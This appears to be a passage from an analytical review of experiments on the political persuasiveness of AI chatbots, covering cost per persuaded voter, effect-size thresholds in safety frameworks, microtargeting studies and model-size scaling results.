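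Other assumptions may make chatbots look too expensive. The finding of equal effects comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer models beat advertisements. If their lead of 20.3 to 13.5 still held after a month, the cost per persuaded voter would fall by about a third, to between $32 and $49. Recruitment also accounts for nearly all of the cost, because running the model cost only about 5 cents per conversation. A company with a popular chatbot already has people's attention. If its users had the same conversations with the same effect, each persuaded voter would cost it about $1. (Getting users to have those conversations is another matter.)

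If the published figures are right, a campaign with $1 million could persuade 10,000 voters through advertisements, or between 13,000 and 21,000 through chatbots, even though a chatbot conversation is no more persuasive than a video. Lower costs also allow groups that could not previously afford it to try to influence an election. An experiment that finds AI and human persuasion equally effective can't rule out the risks created by lower costs, however precise it is.

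The number of people a campaign can reach also limits how many votes it can win. Chen and colleagues estimate that talking to all of Prolific's roughly 110,000 active American users would win 5,500 votes. Showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million adults would win about 57,000 votes, or 0.04% of those adults.

### A small gain on a small effect

A difference of a few scale points or less between two persuaders can still matter a lot to a campaign. If a generic message moves readers by 3 scale points and a tailored one moves them by 4, the tailored message is a third more persuasive. If tailoring adds no cost, each point of persuasion costs a quarter less. If the generic message instead moved readers by 10 points, the same 1-point gain would make the tailored message only a tenth more persuasive.

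Vargiu and Nai report an effect of 1.6 scale points for a tenfold increase in computing power. That is more than half of a 3-point effect, but less than a fifth of GPT-4o's 9-point effect in conversation. Simon describes the advantage of conversations over fixed messages in relative terms, as 41% to 52% depending on the model, which sounds much larger than the actual difference of about 3 scale points.

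Relative gains can also make a small effect look large. Increasing an effect of 0.05 percentage points by a third brings it to less than 0.07, which would matter only in an extremely close race. A relative threshold makes sense when the base effect is already large enough to be a concern. Applying one means dividing the upper bound of the difference by the base effect. With an upper bound of 2.6 scale points and a base effect of 6, the experiment cannot rule out a gain of 43%, even if the estimated gain is close to zero.

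### Thresholds set by AI companies and regulators

AI companies publish safety frameworks that define the capability levels at which a model would be dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. In the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

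Google gives no number for "substantially" or for its "alert thresholds", which should warn staff before a model reaches a dangerous level. It describes the manipulation level as exploratory and research on the subject as nascent. The framework has a lower level for biological and other weapons of mass destruction, which covers harm that is significant but less than severe. It has no such level for manipulation, so a model that could swing a few close local elections might not reach the manipulation level.

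Google measures "additional" harm against a world without generative AI. A model that only replaced equally persuasive and equally expensive human campaigners might therefore add no harm, but a much cheaper one could.

OpenAI used to rate its models on persuasion, and it rated its 2024 model o1 "medium". Chen and colleagues object that the rating relied mainly on people's judgments of how persuasive messages were. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of Google's document, in April 2025. The framework then had no persuasion threshold for an experiment to test.

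European rules come closer to requiring a number. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary code that companies can use to comply with the EU's AI Act for general-purpose AI (GPAI). Signatories must assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The definition covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, and it singles out conversations of several turns and influence that people can't detect. Experiments in which people knowingly read a single message therefore do not closely match this definition.

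Signatories to the code must define "measurable" risk tiers for manipulation and leave a safety margin for weaknesses in their tests and later improvements in the model. The code mentions large samples and statistical power as signs of a sound evaluation. But it lets each company choose its own tiers and express its risk estimates in words such as "moderate" or "critical".

In one place, the code describes something like an equivalence test. A company may treat a new model as similarly safe to an older one if, among other conditions, the new model's benchmark scores are no higher "within a negligible margin of error". The code doesn't define "negligible", so a company with a noisy test could easily claim that two models are equally persuasive. None of these documents contains a threshold that an experimenter could compare with an upper bound.

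### Strict or lenient?

People who favour a strict threshold can point out that wrongly treating a model as safe is worse than wrongly treating it as dangerous. The first mistake may let the model change the result of an election, which usually stands for years, while the second loses the company some money or delays a release. A model's reach can also grow after an experiment ends, as more people use chatbots and rely on them for political information. One of the EU code's recitals, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies the precautionary principle to risks that researchers can't yet fully assess, and tells companies to extrapolate from current adoption rates.

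One argument for a lenient threshold is Simon's point that attention is scarce. If he's right, the low-reach rows of the table are the realistic ones, and even an effect of several points would rarely change a result. Effects may also be smaller in ordinary life than in survey experiments, as the experts Chen and colleagues consulted expect for advertisements. Opposing campaigns can use the same tools, which would partly cancel out their effects. A very strict threshold is also almost impossible to meet, because showing that one message beats another by less than half a scale point can take nearly 62,000 participants.

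Much of this disagreement arises from different assumptions about who is doing the persuading. A campaign or foreign government has to pay for attention and may never reach more than a few percent of voters, so a lenient threshold is reasonable for that threat. A strict threshold better suits the threat from the company behind a popular chatbot, because the company already has an audience and even a small average effect on its users could matter.

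### Reference thresholds

Three thresholds cover most of these cases, and all of them come from outside the experiments that they will be used to judge.

| Threshold | In scale points | In percentage points | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 | 1 | The usual size of advertising effects; roughly enough to flip a 1-point race at 60% reach if nothing fades |
| Lenient | 5 | 5 | Enough to flip a 1-point race at 20% reach if half the effect fades |
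| Relative | A third of the base effect, such as 2 on a base of 6 | A third of the base effect, such as 0.7 on a base of 2.1 | The gain in voters per dollar when the cost falls from $100 to $75 |

The strict and lenient thresholds apply both to AI's effect compared with no persuasion and to the extra effect of one persuader over another. The relative threshold applies only to comparisons between persuaders. It is needed because a 5-point advantage over a message with a 6-point effect would nearly double that effect, which is too large an increase to call limited.

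Someone who expects a reach of 5% could defend a threshold of 10 or even 20 points. But much of the strongest evidence for AI persuasion would then count as showing only small effects. In the largest experiment that Simon describes, an average conversation moved people by around 10 scale points.

Using the same number in both units is a simplification, because the conversion rate varies by experiment. When an experiment reports both units, its own rate is better.

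## Do the microtargeting experiments rule out an advantage from personal data?

Personal data helps a persuader only if a tailored message persuades more than the one the same model would have written without the data. For the kinds of data tested in large experiments on attitude change, the average gain is probably below 1 scale point. Larger gains remain possible on single issues, with richer data, or with better ways of using it.

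### A test of GPT-4 with voter data

The best-known null result comes from Hackenburg and Margetts. Their 8,587 participants were Americans on Prolific, and the sample leaned liberal and Democratic. Participants first reported ten attributes: age, ethnicity, gender, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and political engagement. A web application passed their answers to GPT-4 and showed them the resulting message in the same session. GPT-4 wrote the messages in July 2023, when it was the best publicly available model.

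The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four issues and one of four conditions. Ten percent read nothing. Sixteen percent read an untargeted message, which GPT-4 wrote without any data about them. Sixty-four percent read an accurately targeted message, which drew on one, three, five, seven or nine of their real attributes. The remaining ten percent read a falsely targeted message, which drew on attributes that weren't theirs. Afterwards everyone answered five questions about the issue.

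If the four issues split the sample evenly, each had about 215 people in the control group, 343 who read an untargeted message, 215 who read a falsely targeted one and 1,374 who read an accurately targeted one. The last group is so large because the researchers also wanted to compare different numbers of attributes. Its size adds little precision to the main comparison, which is limited mostly by the 343 people who read an untargeted message. Even an unlimited number of accurately targeted readers would have cut the standard error by only about a tenth. The researchers also didn't ask for opinions beforehand, so they could adjust only for party, ideology and political knowledge.

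The table shows the effect, in scale points, of each kind of message compared with no message. The intervals in the last column are calculated from the rounded effects and p-values, so their last digits are uncertain.

| Issue | Accurate | Untargeted | False | Accurate minus untargeted | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 | +1.65 | −0.7 to 4.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 | −4.65 | −7.4 to −1.9 at the widest |
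| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 | −2.75 | −5.4 to −0.1 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 | −0.66 | −2.8 to 1.5 |
| Average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 | −1.37 | −3.6 to 0.9 |

On two of the four issues, tailoring made the message significantly less persuasive. The average advantage is negative, and the top of its interval is below the strict threshold of 1 point and well below the relative threshold of about 2 points, which is a third of the untargeted effect. This null result is therefore informative about the average over these issues, but much less so about digital privacy alone, where the data are consistent with a gain of 4 points on a base of 6.4.

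Hackenburg and Margetts write in the text that the two kinds of message did not differ statistically on average. The caption of their main figure makes a stronger claim, that microtargeting "does not enhance the persuasive influence of GPT-4". A p-value of 0.226 can't support that claim. The interval nearly does, if "enhance" means a gain of at least 1 point and the claim is about the average.

### Why the published interval is so wide

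The reported p-value implies that the average has a standard error of about 1.1 points, which is surprisingly large. The comparisons for single issues have standard errors of roughly 1.1 to 1.4 points, and averaging four of them should about halve that, to 0.6.

The likely cause is the control group. Each effect in the table is a difference from the people who read nothing, and there were few of them. When we subtract one effect from another, the control group's average cancels out. An analyst who treats the two effects as independent counts the control group's sampling error twice. With a standard deviation of 20 points, roughly what the issue-level results imply, this mistake would produce standard errors of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 for the three comparisons between kinds of message. These match the standard errors implied by the three published p-values.

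Differences in results between the issues could also widen the interval, but this explanation fits the p-values less well. It would give a standard error of about 2.3 for the difference between untargeted and falsely targeted messages, and that difference would not have been significant. Hackenburg and Margetts report that it was significant (p = 0.016).

However, the measured effect of tailoring differed across the four issues. If the true effect were the same on all four, differences this large would appear in fewer than one in a hundred experiments.

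| What we want to know | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published average | −1.4 | 1.1 | −3.6 to 0.9 |
| The average gain on these four issues, comparing the messages directly | −1.3 | 0.6 | −2.5 to 0.0 |
| The average gain on issues in general, treating these four as a sample | −1.6 | 1.4 | −5.9 to 2.7 |

The data nearly rule out an average gain from tailoring on the four issues tested, and are stronger evidence of this than the published p-value suggests. They are weaker evidence about issues in general. With only four issues, the multiplier for the confidence interval is 3.18, and the upper bound of 2.7 points is too high to meet either the strict or the relative threshold. A campaign would also pick the issues on which tailoring helps.

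### Right data against wrong data

Accurately targeted messages beat falsely targeted ones by 1.71 points on average, with a p-value of 0.152. The recovered interval runs from −0.6 to 4.1. Because this comparison measures the difference between accurate and false targeting, the upper end of the interval doesn't show how large an advantage from personal data could be.

A campaign deciding whether to buy data needs to know how a tailored message compares with an untargeted one. The comparison with false targeting tests whether the data need to be correct once GPT-4 has been told to tailor the message. Some of the gap between correctly and falsely targeted messages may also arise because wrong data make a message less persuasive, since one written for a retired churchgoer may put off a young atheist. The falsely targeted messages did 3.1 points worse than the untargeted ones (0.6 to 5.6), so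 a correctly targeted message could beat a falsely targeted one without beating an untargeted one.

Comparing accurately and inaccurately targeted messages is still useful, because it isolates the effect of the data. Both kinds came from the same prompt, which told GPT-4 to act as an expert in microtargeting and not to reveal the data it had been given about the reader. The prompt for untargeted messages had neither instruction, so accurately targeted messages differ from untargeted ones in their instructions as well as their data.

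If the double counting is real, correcting it would narrow the interval for the difference between accurate and false targeting to roughly 0.3 to 3.1 points, which excludes zero. On NATO, the published difference of 4.66 points was already significant. So correct data probably did make GPT-4's messages more persuasive, but the tailoring prompt seems to have made them less persuasive by at least as much. A better prompt might keep the benefit without that loss. I think this is the best reason in the paper's results not to rule out an advantage from personal data.

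### One attribute or nine

Hackenburg and Margetts also tested whether more personal data made messages more persuasive. Each additional attribute added 0.13 points on average (p = 0.20), and the figure caption again says flatly that the number of attributes makes no difference on average.

That figure is small because it is per attribute. Going from one attribute to nine adds eight, for an estimated gain of about 1 point (interval −0.6 to 2.6). On digital privacy, the same calculation gives 2.8 points, with an upper bound near 5.8. These calculations assume that every attribute adds the same amount. When the researchers dropped that assumption and compared one attribute with nine directly, they found no sign of a difference (p = 0.805). Even so, the claim about more attributes has weaker support than the claim about tailoring as a whole.

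The researchers found one significant difference between groups of readers. Targeted messages persuaded people aged 46 or older more than younger people. They also checked gender, education, party, engagement and religion, so one significant result could easily be due to chance.

### Were demographics the wrong data?

Teeny and Matz, who had published positive results of their own, objected in a letter to the journal. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) summarise two complaints in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*. One is that GPT-4 had barely personalised the messages. The other is that a null result was to be expected because the experiment used "simple sociodemographics" when it should have used "rich psychological characteristics".

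The original experiment provides some evidence for the first complaint. Participants said who would find their message most compelling, and those who received an accurately targeted message were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than those who received an untargeted one to choose someone "somewhat similar" to themselves. Hackenburg and Margetts accept the point and had already suggested possible reasons for it. GPT-4 might misjudge what particular groups believe, and training on human feedback might also push a model towards the most common view in a group, so that its message for a Democrat addresses a stereotype.

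They call the second complaint puzzling because party, race, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes, and campaigns can obtain this information. They also point out that several of the studies their critics cite did not measure attitude change in a randomised experiment.

Both complaints concern which kind of tailoring the researchers tested, so a larger sample would not have answered them. The two sides are closer on this than their exchange suggests. Hackenburg and Margetts agree that their result isn't conclusive, and they had suggested treating it as a lower bound on what language models can do with personal data. Their defence of demographics works well for a campaign with a voter file, but less well for a company whose chatbot people confide in. Teeny has since told Kellogg Insight, in *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?*, that AI has allowed "the industrialization of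 influence", by which he means that tailoring a message to one person is now cheap and quick.

### A second null result, with opinions measured first

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two experiments in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on politics in school classrooms with 1,819. They asked participants for their opinions before and after the message, and GPT-4 always argued against the participant's initial view. One group read a generic message, and another read a message GPT-4 wrote after being given the person's age, gender, race, religion, income, occupation, education, location, party and ideology, among other things. Two further groups had a six-turn conversation, and control groups read or chatted about board games.

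Nearly all the treatments moved people, typically by 2.5 to 4 scale points. Argyle and colleagues had predicted that tailored messages would beat generic ones and that conversations would beat both, but found support for neither prediction. They write that their design could reliably detect differences of at least 2 points, or about 1.5 points by a calculation they made afterwards.

A difference of 2 points is large relative to a base effect of 2.5 to 4 points, since it would make a message 50% to 80% more persuasive. Even 1.5 points would be a gain of 38% to 60%, which is more than the relative threshold. The design could therefore easily miss a gain that would be useful to a campaign.

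Argyle and colleagues say only that the two messages had effects of roughly the same size. The main text doesn't give an interval for the difference, but we can estimate its width. If the researchers had 80% power to detect a difference of 1.5 to 2 points, the standard error was between 0.54 and 0.71, which is plausible with a little over 300 people per message in each experiment. If the measured difference was close to zero, the top of the interval would be between 1.0 and 1.4 points in each experiment, and between 0.7 and 1.0 with the two combined. If tailoring came out a point ahead, the top of each interval would be a point higher.

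The microtargeting experiments better support the narrower claim that any gain from personal data must be smaller than theories of persuasion usually predict. That matters to psychologists, but a smaller gain can still be worth having in an election.

The researchers also converted each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning and plotted the results. Tailored and generic messages formed separate clusters, so GPT-4 had written them differently. But when the researchers did the same with one-sentence summaries of each message's main argument, the clusters overlapped. The personal data had changed how GPT-4 presented the argument but not the argument itself. This partly supports the complaint about weak tailoring, although the researchers consider it a strength because it means that differences in argument can't explain their results.

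The conversations in this study can't show whether personal data makes GPT-4 more persuasive. GPT-4 had the participant's background in both kinds of persuasive conversation, so there was no generic conversation to compare them with.

### The most precise estimate

Hackenburg and colleagues did make that comparison in their study of 76,977 British adults. They estimated that personalising a conversation added 0.43 scale points to its effect (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), a statistically significant but small gain. The upper bound is below the strict threshold and is about 7% of the 9.4 points by which the average conversation moved people.

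The personal data went beyond demographics. In the simplest version, the researchers added the participant's initial attitude and written explanation of it to the model's prompt. In other versions, they trained models on conversations that came with personal data, or used a second model to pick the most promising reply for each participant. Those versions also drew on facts such as party, political knowledge, trust in AI and how much the person cared about the issue. Someone's own reasons for holding a view are surely more useful to a persuader than their age. But these reasons aren't a personality profile, so Teeny and Matz could still object.

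No method's estimated gain exceeded 1 point in any of the experiments, though some of the intervals around those estimates may well extend higher. The 0.64 figure is an upper bound on the average across all methods, so the best method's gain could be somewhat larger.

People reveal a lot about themselves in a seven-turn conversation. A model that starts without personal data can respond to what the person writes, and by the third turn it may have much of the information the personalised model had from the start. The 0.43 points measure the gain from having the data in advance. The gain from adapting to the person at all could be larger, and part of it may be included in the advantage of conversations over fixed messages.

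If using personal data cost nothing extra, a gain of 0.43 points on a base of 9.4 would still make each dollar about 5% more effective. A campaign would accept that gain, but it is smaller than what people feared from microtargeting.

### A positive result from debates

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. In 600 short debates, 900 American participants each debated either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents had six facts about the person they were debating: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

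In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, people who debated GPT-4 with access to their personal data had 81% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent than people who debated a human without that data. This headline figure combines the effect of personal data with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4. Without the data, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22%, which was not significant. Salvi and colleagues also compared the two versions of GPT-4 directly and got a p-value of 0.04. The direct comparison is needed because, as Gelman and Stern warn, two effects don't necessarily differ just because one is significant and the other isn't.

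By these figures, personal data raised the odds by about 49%, with an interval from roughly 2% to nearly 120%. This is evidence of some advantage, but its size is very uncertain. Each version of GPT-4 took part in only 150 debates, too few for an increase in the odds of less than about 46% to be significant. Any significant estimate was therefore bound to look large.

The result conflicts with the British study less than it seems to. A gain of 0.43 scale points is very roughly equivalent to a few percent increase in the odds, which is just inside the interval from the debates. If the true gain is that small, Salvi and colleagues were lucky to find it and greatly overestimated it.

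The debates may also have worked differently from ordinary persuasion. Participants had to argue for a side the researchers had picked at random, and in most conditions they came to agree more with that side. The only exception was debates against GPT-4 with personal data, so its advantage may come partly from stopping people from persuading themselves. Salvi and colleagues found no notable difference in style between GPT-4's arguments with and without the data. They suspect that the choice of arguments mattered, but they don't know.

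### Positive results that measure something else

Most of the other positive findings are about how persuasive people think a message is. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), 1,788 people rated advertisements and political appeals written by GPT-3 or ChatGPT. The researchers tested 33 effects, and 20 were significant in the expected direction.

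Most of these tests included no generic message. The researchers asked, for example, whether extraverts preferred an iPhone advertisement written for extraverts to one written for introverts. This compares a matched message with a mismatched one, much like comparing accurate with false targeting. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that such results can't show whether matching helps or mismatching hurts.

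Only their last study included a generic advertisement. ChatGPT wrote advertisements for 297 people whose personality scores the researchers already had, using whichever of three traits was most pronounced in each person. People rated the personalised advertisement for a weekend in Rome 0.43 points higher than the generic one on a seven-point scale, or about 7 points on a scale from 0 to 100 (interval 2 to 12). They were also willing to pay $117 more for the trip, give or take about $110. For Nike sneakers, neither difference was significant. All three personalised Rome advertisements that the researchers print as examples are longer than the generic one, so extra detail could explain some of the gain.

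It is easier to tailor a message about a holiday than one about NATO, and none of the studies measured whether anyone's political views changed. The closest any came was asking people how much they would donate to a politician who gave a speech on climate action. In the stricter version of that test, where each person saw only one speech, matching the speech to people's ideology improved its ratings but had no detectable effect on donations.

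In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) also used ratings. They had ChatGPT rewrite political advertisements to appeal to people who were high or low in openness to experience, a personality trait. British participants then rated how persuasive the advertisements were on a scale from 1 to 5. For each standard deviation of mismatch between the participant's openness and the advertisement's, the rating fell by 0.03 points, which is less than 1 point on a scale from 0 to 100. The interval is narrow, from 0.02 to 0.04. With the older GPT-3, the effect was just short of statistical significance.

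Simchon and colleagues acknowledge that the effects are small, but they argue that small effects add up. They estimate that out of 100,000 people, perfectly matched advertisements would persuade 2,490 more than advertisements with a typical degree of mismatch, and they note that elections are often decided by smaller margins. But they count a person as persuaded if they rate the advertisement above the midpoint of the scale, which could include someone who already supports the party and likes the wording. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many votes the matching would change.

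Ratings are somewhat informative: Simchon and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which ratings correlate at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions. But that leaves most of the variation unexplained, and a message that suits someone's taste may be particularly likely to get a high rating without changing their mind. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025), a later study from the same group, tested pop-up warnings about personality-tailored political advertisements. The targeted messages kept an advantage even when people had been warned.

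### Newer experiments without a generic comparison

Later studies don't necessarily settle the matter, because some don't compare tailored arguments with untailored ones. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o talk with Americans about transgender rights. The model adapted its arguments to each person's answers on a questionnaire about moral values, which is close to the psychological data that Teeny and Matz asked for. The researchers randomly assigned 2,877 people to have such a conversation or none. Support for transgender rights rose by 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations, depending on the measure, but much of the gain had faded a week later.

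This shows that a personalised conversation can persuade, but not that personalisation contributed anything. Crabtree and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary conversation with GPT-4o might have worked as well. They found that conversations that better matched a person's values tended to have larger effects. But they didn't randomly assign how well a conversation matched, and a talkative or sympathetic participant could produce both a better match and a bigger change.

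*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared personality-tailored advertisements written by AI with tailored advertisements written by human experts. Participants chose the AI versions 51.1% of the time, which was not significantly different from an even split. Because both sets of ads were tailored, the result is evidence about how AI compares with human experts and doesn't show whether tailoring helps.

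*The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*, a 2026 review, proposes classifying such studies by the personal information they use, how complex the personalisation is, and how the message reaches people. This would help explain why findings differ, but it would help even more to sort the studies by whether they include a generic message from the same model and whether they measure a change in attitude. Only a few do both.

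### Choosing messages with data on what works

The most striking evidence for targeting comes from a study that didn't use a language model. Ben Tappin and colleagues showed video advertisements about immigration reform and universal basic income to more than 23,000 people, and trained a machine-learning model on the results to predict which advertisement would work best on whom. They then tested its choices on over 5,000 new people. According to *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, from MIT News, choosing advertisements using one attribute, such as party, was 70% more persuasive than showing everyone the single best advertisement. Using more attributes added nothing. The advantage varied a lot between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment.

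A gain of 70% is twice the relative threshold. The comparison is also demanding, because the generic advertisement had already beaten all the others in a large test. These researchers had data on how different kinds of people had responded to each message. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, GPT-4 had only a list of attributes and whatever it had learned about such people in training. Knowing that a reader is a 50-year-old Republican may be of little use without evidence of what persuades 50-year-old Republicans.

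David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News that political campaigns struggle to get this kind of feedback. A campaign rarely learns whose mind it changed, while a company selling products can see who buys them. A chatbot company might get feedback more easily than a campaign, since its users often write what they think.

The nearest equivalent for language models is in the British study, where Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would persuade a given person. Using personal data still increased persuasion by less than 1 point. But the model could choose only among 12 or 20 model-written replies to the same prompt, which may have been too alike for the choice to matter much, whereas Tappin's team could choose between entirely different advertisements. None of these studies gave a language model both such varied messages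 to choose from and that much data on what persuades people.

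## Do the model-size experiments show that larger models will persuade little more?

The main evidence that larger models will persuade little more is a study of model size by Hackenburg and colleagues. They conclude that making models larger, "even by several orders of magnitude, may not significantly increase single-message persuasiveness". This is a forecast about models that didn't exist when they ran the experiment. Their measurements are compatible with this forecast, but also with a gain of 5 scale points or more. Some of the same researchers later found that models can become much more persuasive without getting bigger.

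### What "diminishing returns" means here

The researchers measured size in parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. They trained 22 publicly downloadable models, ranging from 70 million to 72 billion parameters, on the same 10,000 examples of instructions and good responses. This kept differences in later training from obscuring the effect of size. They also tested two commercial models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, which they had to use as supplied. Each of the 24 models wrote three messages on each of ten issues, 720 in all.

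A message from a model of average size, about 38 billion parameters, had an effect of 5.77 scale points (95% interval 4.07 to 7.48). Each increase in parameter count by a factor of about 2.7 (one unit of the natural logarithm) added 1.26 points (0.65 to 1.87). A tenfold increase therefore adds about 2.9 points (1.5 to 4.3), and a doubling adds about 0.9.

This is a clear positive effect. "Diminishing returns" means only that each extra parameter adds less than the one before. Each tenfold increase in parameters adds 2.9 points, whether from 7 billion to 70 billion or from 70 billion to 700 billion. The second increase takes ten times as many extra parameters (630 billion rather than 63 billion), so each one adds a tenth as much on average.

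A gain of 2.9 points is half the average model's effect. It is well above the strict threshold of 1 point and also exceeds the relative threshold, which is a third of the base effect, or about 1.9 points here. Only the lenient threshold of 5 points is above the top of the interval, and that comparison is for a single tenfold increase in model size.

The effect of model size also varies by issue. In *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion with Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the same study, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) showed that size mattered less for messages about affirmative action than for messages about veterans' healthcare. The slope's standard deviation across issues is 0.87, or 2 points per tenfold increase in size. On about two-thirds of issues, a tenfold increase would therefore add between 0.9 and 4.9 points. The researchers suggest that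 size may increase persuasion proportionally, adding most on issues where all models are persuasive. The estimated correlation is 0.35, but its interval runs from −0.43 to 0.86, so the data don't show whether this is right.

### Two curves and two forecasts

The forecast of little further gain comes from a log-logistic curve, which levels off towards a maximum, and not from the slope of 1.26. That slope comes from the preregistered analysis, which the researchers had committed to before collecting the data. They then tried several other curves, and the log-logistic fitted best. They extended it from 300 billion parameters, the size they assumed for the two commercial models, to 30 trillion.

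| Curve | AIC | Average error for a left-out model | Gain from 300 billion to 30 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic: levels off | 187,906 | 1.40 | 1.25 points |
| Log-linear: same gain for each multiplication | 187,915 | 1.47 | 5.8 points (3.0 to 8.6) |
| Power law: keeps rising, slightly faster than log-linear | 187,917 | 1.51 | up to about 5 points |

The log-linear forecast is the preregistered slope times 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100. The power-law forecast comes from a different analysis, of individual answers, so it isn't strictly comparable. The log-logistic gain is just above the strict threshold and would rarely matter in an election, but the log-linear gain is larger than the whole effect of the average model in the study. Hackenburg and colleagues write that the difference between 1 and 5 points can be highly consequential in politics.

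The data don't clearly show which of these curves fits better. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) scores how well a curve fits, with a penalty for each adjustable number in it, and lower scores are better. A gap of 9 usually counts as substantial, but this calculation treats about 19,500 readers as independent evidence about the shape of the curve, when all of them read messages from the same 24 models. On BIC, a similar score with a heavier penalty, the two curves are only 1.5 apart, which is negligible.

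To test each curve, the researchers left out one model at a time, fitted the curve to the other 23, and predicted the average attitude of people who had read the missing model's messages. The log-logistic curve's predictions were off by 1.40 points on average and the log-linear curve's by 1.47. So the curves' average errors differ by 0.07 points for models of the sizes tested, but their forecasts for a model of 30 trillion parameters differ by more than 4 points.

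A confidence interval around a fitted curve is too narrow outside the range of the data because it assumes that the curve has the right shape. The interval of 3.0 to 8.6 points reflects uncertainty about the slope of the log-linear curve, but not about whether the log-linear pattern continues. The log-logistic forecast of 1.25 points is below that interval. All the curves have to pass close to the same 24 results within the tested range, but they can diverge beyond it because there are no results to constrain them.

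In the preregistered analysis, the researchers tested for a bend by adding quadratic and cubic terms, and found no evidence that these improved the fit. The evidence for levelling off therefore comes entirely from the exploratory analysis, though the preregistered test doesn't show that the line is straight.

Much also depends on the two commercial models, because they are the only ones above 72 billion parameters. Nobody outside the companies knows how big they are. The researchers assumed 300 billion parameters as a cautious minimum and cite unconfirmed reports of about 1.7 trillion. When they repeated the analysis with 1.7 trillion, the log-logistic curve's advantage in fit grew, with AIC gaps of 15 to 25. This makes sense, because if it took a much bigger model to produce the same persuasive effect, size must be adding less.

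These two models also had different post-training, the training after the initial text-prediction stage that shapes how a model responds. If the companies' post-training made them less persuasive, the curve would appear to level off even if size still mattered. The researchers considered this unlikely because both models complied fully with requests for persuasive messages. But a model can comply and still be less persuasive than it could be, and later experiments found large differences in persuasiveness between versions of a single commercial model.

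In the 2024 version of the study, the researchers reported both a "log scaling law" and an "imminent ceiling" on the gains from size. These claims don't fit together well, because a logarithm has no ceiling. In the published version, they write more cautiously that we "may soon reach an effective ceiling".

### Was Claude 3 Opus no better than a small model?

The researchers found that GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus were "not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B", a model with 7 billion parameters. They show the intervals for these comparisons only in a chart, but we can estimate their width.

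The experiment split readers of AI messages equally between four size groups. The smallest group contained 14 models and the largest contained two, so about 350 people read a message from Qwen1.5-7B and about 2,400 read one from Claude 3 Opus. The published AIC values imply that individual answers had a standard deviation of about 30 points. Adjusting for party, ideology and political knowledge might have reduced this to 25. With a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points, the difference between the two models has a standard error of 1.4 to 1.7 points.

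If the two models had tied exactly, the top of the 95% interval for the gap between them would be about 3 points. If Claude 3 Opus had led by just under a statistically significant amount, the top would be about 6 points. Unless Qwen1.5-7B came out ahead, the comparison can't rule out a gap of at least half the average model's effect. The comparison can't meet the strict or the relative threshold.

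The log-linear trend predicts a gap of 4.7 points between models of 7 billion and 300 billion parameters, and the experiment had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large. So the null result is some evidence that the trend overstates the difference between these two models. But the researchers picked Qwen1.5-7B because it did well. With 14 models in the smallest group and about 350 readers each, at least one was likely to look more persuasive than it was.

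In a later study of conversations with British adults, Hackenburg and colleagues measured an effect of 5.4 points for Qwen1.5-7B, which the first experiment had also tested, and 8.4 for GPT-4o. The difference is 3.0 points, with an interval of 1.9 to 4.1 at the widest, so GPT-4o was about 55% more persuasive. A stronger model may have a larger advantage in conversations than in short messages, and the later study compared Qwen1.5-7B with GPT-4o rather than Claude 3 Opus. Still, with more people and a measure of opinion before the conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues detected a gap of a size that the first experiment could not rule out.

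If small models did match the leading ones, that would be only partly reassuring, because anyone who can run a 7-billion-parameter model could already produce messages as persuasive as those of the best models of 2024. Running a model of that size takes only a powerful personal computer. Hackenburg and colleagues draw the same conclusion in their study of model size and warn that it could widen the range of people able to run influence campaigns.

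### Does size only help models stay on topic?

Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest why the gains from size might stop. They gave each message a "task completion" score from 0 to 3, with one point each for being legible, staying on topic and arguing for the side it was assigned. GPT-4 scored the messages, after its scores matched those of human raters 96% of the time on a sample of 200.

Models that averaged 2 or less didn't persuade people at all, and persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. Larger models had higher scores, and when the researchers adjusted for the score, the link between size and persuasiveness shrank towards zero and was no longer significant. The two commercial models already had perfect scores. If larger models persuade more only because they more reliably write coherent messages for the right side, then increasing the size of a model that always does so won't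 make it more persuasive.

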